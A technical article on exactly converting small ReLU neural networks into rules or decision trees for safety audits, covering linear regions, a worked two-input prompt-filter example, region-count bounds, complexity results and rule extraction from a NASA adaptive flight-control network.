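# Exact rule extraction for auditing safety-critical neural network components

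## What exact rule extraction is

Exact rule extraction rewrites a trained neural network as a set of if-then rules, a decision tree or a list of linear formulas that gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain. It works for networks whose units compute piecewise linear functions (functions made of straight pieces), and in practice the network has to be fairly small. Its appeal is strongest in safety work, where someone has to vouch for a component before it goes into service. Engineers have built or proposed small networks for flight control, aircraft collision avoidance and filtering dangerous prompts before they reach a language model.

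An auditor usually begins with test results. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard routine, in which developers train a network on one set of examples and evaluate it on a separate test set. A good score "may indicate" that the network copes with new inputs. But a test set is finite, and even two inputs that vary continuously between 0 and 1 have infinitely many combinations. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in networks that are supposed to prove a control system stable. Such a network can meet its conditions at every sampled point and still violate them at points in between. To establish a claim about all inputs, the auditor has to analyze the network's own arithmetic.

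### Units, patterns and regions

These networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes this as an either/or condition. If s is the weighted sum plus the bias and z is the output, then either s ≤ 0 and z = 0, or s ≥ 0 and z = s. Both cases are linear, and they overlap at s = 0, where both give z = 0.

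A ReLU network is nonlinear only because its units switch on and off. An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network computes one linear formula. With two input variables, the region is a polygon. With more, it is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents.

A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, though many may never occur. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four units. Only 22 of its 64 conceivable patterns occur anywhere in the input square. The next section covers how fast the number of patterns that occur grows with the size of the network.

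### From a pattern to a rule

Sudjianto and colleagues also give the procedure for getting from a pattern to a formula. For a given pattern, they set the weights of every unit that is off to zero, so that nothing passes through it. They leave the other units alone, because a unit that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged. The network is now a stack of linear layers, which multiplies out into a single linear formula.

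For a network with two hidden layers, let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the biases. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Under the chosen pattern, the output for an input x is

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The part in brackets is a constant, and the product in front of x is a list of coefficients, one for each input. If the network has several outputs, each output has its own list.

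This formula holds only where the pattern holds, so the region needs a description too. Each unit that is on contributes the inequality "weighted sum greater than zero", and each unit that is off contributes "weighted sum at most zero". For units in the first layer, these are already inequalities in the inputs. A unit in a deeper layer depends on earlier units, but the pattern fixes which of those are on, so the same masked multiplication turns its weighted sum into a linear expression in x. The region is therefore described by one linear inequality per hidden unit.

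If no input satisfies all the inequalities together, the pattern never occurs and the auditor can discard it. If some inputs do, some of the inequalities are often redundant. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, remove these with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. For each inequality, they find the largest value its left-hand side can take while all the others hold. If that value is within the inequality's bound, the inequality is redundant and they remove it. When the network's output is a decision, adding one more inequality, such as "output greater than zero", turns the description of the region into a rule.

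The same information can also be represented as a decision tree. An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, while an oblique decision tree, as defined in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026), compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so its cuts through the input space can be slanted. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how the on/off states of ReLUs yield such a tree. The root tests the first unit, the next level tests the second, and so on. The tests on a level can differ from branch to branch. In one of the paper's toy examples, the second unit's weighted sum is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 if the first unit is off and −3x₂ + 8 if it is on.

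Each path from root to leaf then corresponds to one activation pattern, and a network with n units gives a tree of depth n, as *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) notes. The leaf holds the linear formula for that pattern. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one where signals run only from input to output) has a tree of this kind that equals it on every input. The paper also mentions the difficulty of finding and storing all the pieces.

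### A filter with two inputs

A network small enough to convert by hand shows the whole procedure. Suppose that a prompt filter receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The filter blocks the prompt when its score, 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, is positive.

The unit h₁ switches on where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and h₂ switches on where x₁ exceeds x₂. These two boundaries are the diagonals of the input square, and they cut it into four equal triangles, one for each of the four on/off patterns. When both units are on, for example, the score is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, which simplifies to x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5.

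| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Score | Can the filter block here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | −0.5 | No |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | No, the score is below −0.5 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5 | Yes, if x₁ + x₂ > 1.25 |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 | Yes, if x₁ + 3x₂ > 2.5 |

Only the two patterns with h₁ on can lead to a block. In both of them the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 turns out to be superfluous. With h₂ off this is obvious, because a sum above 1.25 is also above 1. With h₂ on it takes a line of algebra: x₁ + 3x₂ equals 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), so if x₁ is greater than x₂ and the total exceeds 2.5, then x₁ + x₂ must exceed 1.25. The whole filter comes down to two rules:

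- Block if x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1.25.
- Block if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ > 2.5.

It allows everything else.

The unpruned tree tests h₁, then h₂ on each side, then the sign of the score on each of the four resulting branches, for a total of seven tests and eight leaves. When h₁ is off, the output is always "allow", so that side collapses into one leaf, leaving four tests and five leaves. The root tests whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. If it does not, the output is "allow". If it does, the next test is whether x₁ exceeds x₂. If it does, the last test is whether x₁ + 3x₂ exceeds 2.5. Otherwise, the last test is whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.25. The output is "block" if the last test is true and "allow" if it is false.

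The "allow" leaf on the side where h₁ is off covers two different formulas, so the pruned tree still reproduces the filter's decision exactly but no longer reproduces its score. An auditor who also needs the score, perhaps because another component uses it, has to keep all four formulas. "The same output" therefore means little until someone specifies what counts as the output.

### Checking the filter against a specification

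A specification is a precise statement of the outputs allowed for a stated set of inputs. For example, a specification might require the filter to block whenever both inputs are at least 0.9. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the relevant sum is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8 and so above 1.25. If x₁ > x₂, the sum is x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least 3.6 and so above 2.5. The filter blocks in both cases, and these are the only possible cases, so the specification holds for every input it covers.

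A stricter requirement is that the filter must block whenever x₁ is at least 0.9, whatever x₂ is. A tester who tried (0.9, 0.6), (0.95, 0.8) and (1, 1) would see the filter block all three. But at (1, 0.4), x₁ + 3x₂ is 2.2, so the score is −0.3 and the filter lets the prompt through.

A program called a verifier could have settled both questions without listing any rules. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines neural network verification as determining whether a property holds for all inputs in a given set. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A verifier answers SAT if some input breaks the specification and UNSAT if none does, and a complete verifier always reaches the correct answer given enough time. For the filter, the correct answers are UNSAT when both inputs must be at least 0.9 and SAT when only x₁ must be. *The 6th International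 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists its results in this form. For one problem, the verdict is SAT, and the five tools with a recorded time took between 6.29 and 17.2 seconds.

Exact extraction has to compete with verifiers. If an auditor only wants to know whether a specification holds, and a verifier can check that in seconds, the work of extracting rules needs some other justification.

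### Exact rules and surrogates

Most early work on rule extraction was not exact. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces the field to the late 1980s, to Stephen Gallant's "connectionist expert systems" and to KBANN, a system that put human knowledge into a network, refined it by training and then read updated rules back out. The rules from these methods approximate the trained network, and the paper calls the resulting gap in fidelity irreducible. Fidelity is how well the rules match the network, commonly measured as the share of inputs on which they agree.

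*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) distinguishes methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs from methods that use its weights and units. An input-output method yields a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Methods that use the weights are not always exact either. Of the two that the paper proposes, one reproduces the network completely, while the other gives up some fidelity for a more compact tree.

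Rules that match a network on most inputs can still satisfy a specification that the network violates. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports rules with 91.8% fidelity to the underlying network on a data set from a gamma-ray telescope, so the rules and the network disagree on roughly one case in twelve. The fidelity figure doesn't show where they disagree, which is what matters for an audit. For example, a surrogate for the two-input filter with the single rule "block if x₁ + x₂ > 1.25" agrees with the filter on 95.3% of the input square. It also satisfies the specification "block whenever x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is at least 0.4", since the sum is then at least 1.3, but the filter violates that specification at (1, 0.4). An auditor who checked the surrogate would approve a filter that lets through prompts it should block. Higher average fidelity would not rule this out, because even a small region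 of disagreement can lie where the specification applies.

Woods and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, reject surrogates because a distilled model (their word for one trained to imitate another) may not reflect the original's decisions and so cannot guarantee its safety. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, add that measuring the quality of such an approximation is an open problem. With an exactly equivalent tree, they can verify the tree while the network keeps running in the controller, but only because the two always choose the same action.

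The definition includes the words "in a stated domain" because a list of extracted rules may not cover every input. Sudjianto and colleagues list only the regions that contain training data, since going through every possible pattern would be unrealistic, and one of their plots shows large areas of the input space with no formula. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, likewise build only the branches that training examples reach, though they can add more later. Each formula on such a list is exact, but the list supports no conclusion about regions outside it, and those may be the regions that safety auditors are most worried about. If the training data for the two-input filter had never included a case with x₁ greater than x₂, the rule that applies at (1, 0.4) would be missing.

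The algebra is exact for real numbers, but computers round them. Monke and colleagues find that their trees and networks agree up to machine precision, which is probably good enough for most purposes. An input very close to a boundary could still fall on one side in the tree and the other in the network.

### What an audit could want from the rules

An auditor could want a proof. Within a region the output is linear, and a linear formula on a bounded region with flat sides takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to find the minimum. Yarbrough and colleagues use this fact to check that a network's output is positive across a region. The same method works for the filter. The points where both inputs are at least 0.9 form a small square, which the line x₁ = x₂ divides into two triangles. The scores at the corners of those triangles are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, so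 the score never drops below 1.1 in the square. Anyone can redo this calculation without trusting a verifier's code, but they do have to trust that the list of regions is complete.

Another is a readable account of what the component does. Woods and colleagues argue that this is valuable even for a provably safe system, because users may not trust it on a regulator's word alone. But exact rules can still be hard to read. In their method, each extra unit adds a constraint to a region's description before pruning, and each extra input adds a term to every constraint. They concede that the resulting explanations are "arguably not very satisfying". Describing a region by its corners is shorter when there are few inputs, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Monke and colleagues also warn that their exact trees may be too complex to understand, and turn to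 summaries of how much each input contributes. The filter's two rules are easy to read mainly because there are only two and each mentions only two quantities.

The auditor could also want a complete list of failures. A SAT answer with the single input (1, 0.4) doesn't show how large the set of failures is, but the rules do. Among inputs with x₁ at least 0.9, the filter fails to block exactly when x₁ + 3x₂ is at most 2.5. These inputs form a four-sided area with corners at (0.9, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and roughly (0.9, 0.53), which is just under 52% of the inputs that the specification covers.

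Yarbrough and colleagues get part of the way to such a list in an example with eight hidden units. Their program divides the input square into 16 regions, finds violations in ten of them and returns counterexamples for those ten, which are then used in training. Counterexamples may be enough for retraining, but an auditor deciding whether to accept a component as it stands would rather have the whole area where violations occur, to compare it with the inputs the component will receive in service. For instance, if x₂ never falls below 0.6 when x₁ is high, none of the filter's failures can occur.

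## How many rules a network needs

The two-input filter has two units, and all four combinations of on and off occur somewhere in the input square. Each additional unit doubles the number of conceivable on-off patterns. With 100 units there are 2¹⁰⁰, far more than any computer could list. But when a network has few inputs, most of these patterns require contradictory conditions, so they never occur. The number that do occur depends as much on the number of inputs as on the number of units.

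### One hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) reduces the count to an old geometry problem: "Into how many regions do n hyperplanes split space?" A hyperplane is a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. Each unit's hyperplane is the set of inputs where its weighted sum plus bias is zero. The unit is active on one side and inactive on the other.

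Let R(m, d) be the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make in a space of d dimensions. Suppose that m − 1 hyperplanes are already there and someone adds another. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and since the new one has d − 1 dimensions, there are at most R(m − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, which adds one region. Therefore

R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

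With no hyperplanes there is one region. The binomial C(m, i), the number of ways to choose i things out of m, follows the same kind of rule: C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1). Adding up the binomials from i = 0 to i = d gives the solution:

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky for the same formula. The hyperplanes reach this maximum exactly when they are in general position, which in a plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Three such lines enclose a triangle and make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, not 8, because no point lies on the outer side of all three lines at once.

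If m is at most d, the sum contains every binomial from C(m, 0) to C(m, m), and any further terms are zero. These binomials count all the subsets of m things, so the total is 2ᵐ. A network with at least as many inputs as hidden units may therefore have all 2ᵐ patterns.

With 20 units, the bound on the number of regions rises from 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 for 2 inputs to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, for 20 inputs. With 128 units and 384 inputs, it is 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a program that listed a billion regions per second would need roughly 10²² years. The last case is relevant to prompt filters that read an embedding (the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text), since embeddings often have hundreds of entries.

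A trained network can have far fewer regions than the bound allows when only a limited range of inputs matters. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 20 units on two inputs and found 91 regions in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each line that passes through a square adds a region, and so does each crossing of two lines inside it. If all 20 lines pass through this square, only 70 of the 190 possible crossings fall inside it.

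Sharing weights also lowers the count. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so its hyperplanes are usually not in general position. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) derive the exact maximum for one such layer in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* and find that it is much smaller than the general formula gives.

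### What depth adds

A second layer can reuse the boundaries of the first, which Montúfar and colleagues describe as folding. If a layer maps several parts of the input space to the same values, whatever the next layer does with those values applies to all of those parts.

Two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1. The combination 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, so a second layer of the same kind gives the same output for both, and any bend it makes at 0.4 appears at both x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. Each added layer doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten layers with 20 units in total give 1,024 pieces, while 20 units in one layer give at most 21.

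Montúfar and colleagues prove a general version for layers at least as wide as the number of inputs. With d inputs and n units in each layer, some choice of weights makes every layer except the last multiply the number of regions by at least ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down, and the last layer multiply it by the one-layer sum. With two inputs, two layers of 10 units can therefore have at least 25 × 56 = 1,400 regions, while one layer of 20 can have at most 211. Three layers of 10 can have at least 35,000, while one layer of 30 can have at most 466.

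The number of regions also has an upper bound below 2ᵐ, quoted by Xiong and colleagues. When no layer is narrower than the input, this bound is the product of the maximum number of regions each layer could create on its own. For a network with two inputs and layers of 10 and 5 units, it is 56 × 16 = 896. Xu and colleagues trained a network of this shape. The first layer divided their input square into 20 regions, and the second increased the total to only 41. Many of the second layer's boundaries did not pass through a given first-layer region.

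### Why trained networks stay below the maximum

The networks with the most regions occur over a range of weight settings. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights doesn't destroy any region, so a random draw has some chance of producing such a network, though that chance may be tiny.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study the average over random weights. For a network with N units and d inputs, where N is at least d, they prove that the expected number of regions per unit of input volume is at most

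(T·N)ᵈ / d!

for some constant T. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. The theorem applies to feedforward networks that don't share weights, on a large enough cube of inputs, under four conditions:

- The weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- The biases do too, even after the weights and the other biases are fixed.
- The units' weighted sums do not, on average, change too steeply as the input changes.
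- The biases do not cluster too tightly around particular values.

The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where a region ends at a point where some unit switches on or off. For one unit to produce many such points, its weighted sum has to cross the switching level repeatedly. This requires either steep swings or weights that fit together precisely, as in the folding example, and random weights rarely produce either.

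Training could in principle break the last two conditions, and Hanin and Rolnick say there is no prior reason why the constants in those conditions must stay bounded. They tested this by training networks with three layers of 32 units to memorize arbitrary labels for random points in a plane, a task where having many regions helps. The estimate for a network of this size is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the number never rose beyond a small multiple of that during training. The folding theorem allows more than 34 million regions for the same architecture. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce the folded networks, at least for small networks of this kind.

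This only partly helps extraction, because the number of inputs is still in the exponent. For 96 units, the same estimate gives about 68 million regions with five inputs and about 18 trillion with ten. When the inputs outnumber the units, the theorem's bound returns to 2ᴺ. A one-layer network with random weights reaches the geometric maximum over the whole input space, so the "surprisingly few" patterns are few only compared with what deep networks could produce. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick found modest counts of regions along lines and planes through the input space, but these counts don't show how many regions the full space contains.

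### Six definitions of a region

So far a linear region has meant a set of inputs with the same activation pattern, but other authors define it differently. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, find six definitions in common use and give a small network for which these definitions do not all give the same count. The network has inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and the output max(−y, min(0, −x)).

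| Definition | What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with full dimension (in a plane, one with an area) | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex pieces that meet face to face, with one formula on each | 4 |
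| Open connected region | A largest possible connected set with one formula, without its boundary | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible connected set with one formula and full dimension, boundary included | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one formula, connected or not, if they have full dimension | 3 |

The network has only three formulas. Its output is 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where x is positive and y is greater than x, and −y everywhere else. The activation patterns divide the plane more finely. Two of the first-layer units compute ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), which are both off when y is exactly 0, so the two halves of that line have their own patterns. Excluding the line leaves five regions, and the formula is −y on three of them. The two on the right, where x is positive, join into one convex set. Adding the third would make the set nonconvex, so the count is four when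 each set must be convex. The last three definitions allow nonconvex sets.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that the count never rises from one row of this table to the next. The counts in the last three rows can also differ, and the paper gives a function for which they are 9, 8 and 7 regions. For example, if two areas of the plane have the same formula and touch only at a single point, the closed definition joins them and the open one keeps them separate.

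### Which count an auditor needs

A rule of the form "if all these inequalities hold, the output is this formula" always applies to a convex set. In the example, the output is −y on a single connected region, but that region needs two rules. The last three definitions can therefore understate the length of a rule list. The first overstates it, because flat regions don't need their own rules. A ReLU network is continuous, so the formula from a neighbouring region also gives the right output there. For an auditor who needs the exact score, the convex count is the best guide to how much they must read. It may be a poor guide to the work of extraction, since a program that goes from pattern to pattern has to visit the proper activation regions before it can merge any.

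If only the decision matters, merging can go much further. For example, a network with 20 inputs and 40 units, two for each input, can add up ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) over all the inputs. Each difference equals xᵢ, so the output is x₁ + … + x₂₀. The network has over a million proper activation regions, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs, but the same formula holds in all of them. A filter that blocks when this sum exceeds 3 therefore needs only one rule. For any single yes/no decision, each region adds at most one blocking rule, so the number of regions is an upper bound on the number of blocking rules, which may be much smaller.

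It can be hard to tell whether the rules collapse in this way. For networks with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give a fast test for whether a network computes a single formula everywhere. It groups the units that share a hyperplane and checks whether their bends cancel. With two hidden layers the same question is NP-complete, meaning a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking whether two networks compute the same function is also fast with one hidden layer and intractable in general with two or more. This matters to an auditor who is told that a simplified network is equivalent to the original.

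### How hard it is to count

Counting the regions is hard, even without finding the regions themselves. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The binomial sum is easy to evaluate, but it is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, and the proof uses hyperplanes that all pass through the origin. The sum also covers the whole space, while an auditor usually cares about a box.

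With more layers, even roughly estimating the number of regions is intractable in the worst case. The proof starts from a logical formula with n variables and builds a network with three hidden layers. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. If some assignment does, the network has small bumps around it and at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions. A fast algorithm that estimated the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 could distinguish these cases, which would solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution. For two hidden layers, the factor is smaller but still nearly exponential. These results apply to the last four definitions in the table, not the two based on activation patterns.

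Memory is less of an obstacle. A program can count activation regions by going through the on/off patterns one at a time, using linear programming to check whether each occurs, and storing only a running total. Stargalla and colleagues show that polynomial space (memory that grows moderately with the size of the network) is enough to count both kinds of activation region and affine regions. The running time still doubles with each added unit. Twenty units require about a million linear programs, which is manageable, but the method is infeasible for 128 units.

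All this is about worst cases. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that networks trained in the usual way may allow faster counting because they tend to have fewer regions.

### Why one specification can be easier

Checking a specification is also hard in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof by Froese and coauthors that deciding whether any input gives a positive output is NP-complete, even for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. But a verifier can save work in several ways that a program listing every region cannot.

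If a network violates its specification, a single input is enough to prove it, and running the network once on that input confirms the violation. Xu and colleagues use a method that moves from region to neighboring region and can stop at any time, including when it finds a violation (see the section on aircraft collision avoidance). Producing a complete list of rules can't be cut short this way, because the time needed grows at least in proportion to the number of rules.

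If the specification holds, a verifier can often prove it for many regions at once. For example, the two-input filter may be required to block whenever both inputs are at least 0.9. On those inputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 0.8, so h₁ is on and at least 0.8. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.1, so h₂ is at most 0.1. The score 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is therefore at least 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.0, and the filter blocks. This proof holds whether h₂ is on or off. The true minimum is 1.1, so the bound is slightly loose, but it is enough to prove the requirement.

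The same reasoning helps more in larger networks. If rough bounds show that 118 of 128 units can't switch anywhere in the specified set, at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns remain to check. Narrow specifications tend to benefit most, because a small set of inputs crosses few boundaries. A broad specification on a network with many inputs may leave dozens of units undecided, and then the number of patterns to check can grow exponentially, as it does in extraction.

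### Could a cleverer tree be short?

A tree doesn't have to use the network's own on/off boundaries, so a large number of regions does not prove that every equivalent tree is large. The 40-unit network above has over a million regions, but an equivalent tree needs only one test. The objection fails only if some small network computes a function for which every tree is large.

For ordinary trees, parity is such a function. The inputs are n bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. An ordinary tree tests one bit at a time. Changing any single bit changes the output, so no path can stop before it has tested all n, and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves. For 20 bits, that is 1,048,576. A ReLU network needs only 20 units. If s is the sum of the bits, the expression

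ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

goes back and forth between 0 and 1 as s increases, and equals the parity at every whole number.

Oblique tests avoid this problem. The network's 20 units switch at parallel hyperplanes, so there are only 21 regions. An oblique tree can test whether s exceeds 10, then narrow the range, and reach one of 21 leaves after at most five tests. *Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries* (Amireddy, Jayasurya and Sarma, 2023) proves that five is the best possible for a broad class of tests, those whose answer can't go from yes to no when a bit changes from 0 to 1. In the worst case, such a tree needs log₂(k + 1) tests, rounded up, where k is the largest number of times the output can change as bits switch from 0 to 1. For parity on 20 bits, k is 20, which gives five tests. However, a test such as "s > 10" involves every input, so the short tree may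 be harder to relate to any particular input than the long one.

For other functions, at least one kind of oblique rule set must be far larger than the network. *Lower bounds for linear decision lists* (Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) studies lists of oblique tests in which each test either gives the final answer or passes the input to the next test. It considers a function that takes n pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits differ in more than half of the pairs. For large n, any such list for this function needs at least 2^(0.18n) entries. A ReLU network needs only two units per pair, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), whose sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. With 200 pairs, the network has 400 inputs and 400 units, while the list has at least 2³⁶ entries, or about 69 billion.

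A tree can branch on both answers to a test, so it may be shorter than any list. Amireddy and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some explicit problems require oblique trees of exponential size. The tree results that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe apply only to trees with restricted branching or to tests whose weights are not too large. So oblique tests can greatly shorten a rule set, but there is no general guarantee that they will.

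Sometimes a description must be large because it must be exact. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, construct functions of n bits that a narrow ReLU network with n + 1 layers computes exactly. Any network with d layers of width w that computes the same function exactly must have wᵈ of order 2ⁿ or more, so a three-layer network needs a width of order 2^(n/3). They note that the bound depends on infinite accuracy. A circuit of moderate size can compute the rounded output, even at an exponentially fine precision. An auditor who accepts a score correct to many decimal places may therefore need a far smaller description than one who requires the exact value.

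## Flight control software and what certifiers ask for

Researchers proposed rule extraction for verifying flight software more than twenty years ago. By 2004, NASA had flown a modified F-15 whose control system included a neural network that kept learning during flight. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias turned a network of this type into if-then rules that a safety reviewer could read. The rules only approximated the network. The researchers also compared the rules with the project's requirements documents.

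### A network that learned in flight

The network belonged to the Intelligent Flight Control project, which NASA ran with Boeing, West Virginia University and a research institute where Darrah and colleagues worked. Its goal was a control system that could adapt to failures, such as a broken actuator (a device that moves a control surface). To adapt, the system needed current values for the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how changes in the aircraft's motion and controls affect the forces and turning moments on it. One network, which engineers trained before the flight and then froze, supplied baseline values. A second network learned corrections during the flight.

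Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* describes a "complete absence of analytical certification methods" for neural networks, which mostly confined them to advisory roles. The second network was a particular problem because it changed after deployment, which traditional software assurance doesn't account for.

That network was a dynamic cell structure, which works differently from a ReLU network. Each unit stores a point in the input space, and an input belongs to the unit whose point is nearest. This divides the space into cells, one per unit. As the network learns, the points of the nearest unit and its neighbors move toward each new input, and the network can add units.

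To extract rules, Darrah and colleagues recorded which cell each training input fell into. For each cell, they took the smallest and largest value of every input variable and joined these ranges with "and" to form the rule's condition. The rule's conclusion was a category or, for numerical outputs, another set of ranges. One flight rule applies when the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude between about 20,271 and 21,234, the angle of attack between 2.15 and 2.46, and the sideslip angle between −0.079 and 0.004. The rule's output is a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for one of the pitching derivatives.

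They measured agreement on the Iris data, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. In each of five rounds, they trained the network on 120 flowers and tested it on the other 30. The rules and the network chose the same species 82% of the time. They gave no agreement figure for the flight simulator data and described the accuracy of the rules as still under investigation.

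### Why the boxes disagreed with the network

A small example shows how this kind of rule can fail to match the cell it describes. Suppose one unit stores the point (0, 0), another stores (4, 2), and the training inputs in the first unit's cell are (1, 2) and (2, 0). The extracted rule covers the box 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The input (0, 0) is in the first unit's cell but outside the box, while (2, 2) is inside the box but nearer to the second unit's point.

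The true border between the two cells is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 5. In general, an input v is nearer to a stored point w than to another stored point u exactly when

2(u − w)·v < |u|² − |w|².

This is an oblique test, so a few such inequalities describe each cell exactly. There is one cell per unit, so the number of cells doesn't grow exponentially either. Elsarrar's thesis *Rule Extraction and Insertion* (2019), which Darrah supervised, describes a second extraction algorithm that agrees with the network 100% of the time. People can't easily understand its rules, but a computer can run them in place of a fixed network. The readable box rules could be much less accurate than the network. In one of Elsarrar's tests on forest-fire records, the network was 81.5% accurate and its box rules were 65.7% accurate.

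Darrah and colleagues had foreseen this trade-off, warning that an explicit description of the cells might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

### What a reviewer could do with the rules

Darrah and colleagues' most direct proposal was to compare the ranges in the rules with those in the requirements. For example, if the first two units started at zero by mistake, the network might form cells outside the flight envelope (the conditions in which the aircraft may fly), and a reviewer could notice this in the rules. But in the published procedure every bound comes from a recorded input, so a reviewer could detect a misplaced unit from the rules only if some recorded inputs lay outside the envelope.

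Another proposal was that a reviewer could compare neighboring rules to check requirements that nobody has written down precisely, such as that the derivatives should change smoothly from one part of the envelope to the next. Two of the flight rules meet at an angle of attack of about 2.15, and their ranges for the pitching derivative are 0.346 to 0.409 and 0.406 to 0.478. The derivative could therefore change smoothly there or jump by up to 0.13.

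Reviewers could also use the rules to identify unusual conditions that need more simulation, particularly after a failure, and could check the rules with a model checker, a program that tests a formal model against a specification. However, the rules describe the network only as it was when they were extracted. Darrah and colleagues suggested extracting rules repeatedly to follow the network as it adapts, but that would not establish what it will do after its next update.

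### Checking a rule against the network

A model checker can prove properties of the rules, but the proof applies to the network only if the rules are true of it. Thrun published a way to check this in 1994. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* calls the method validity-interval analysis. The method gives each unit a range that its value must lie in. To check a rule, it assumes that some input satisfies the rule's conditions but produces the wrong output. It then uses linear programming to narrow the ranges, working forward from the inputs and backward from the output. If the ranges contradict each other, no such input exists, which proves the rule.

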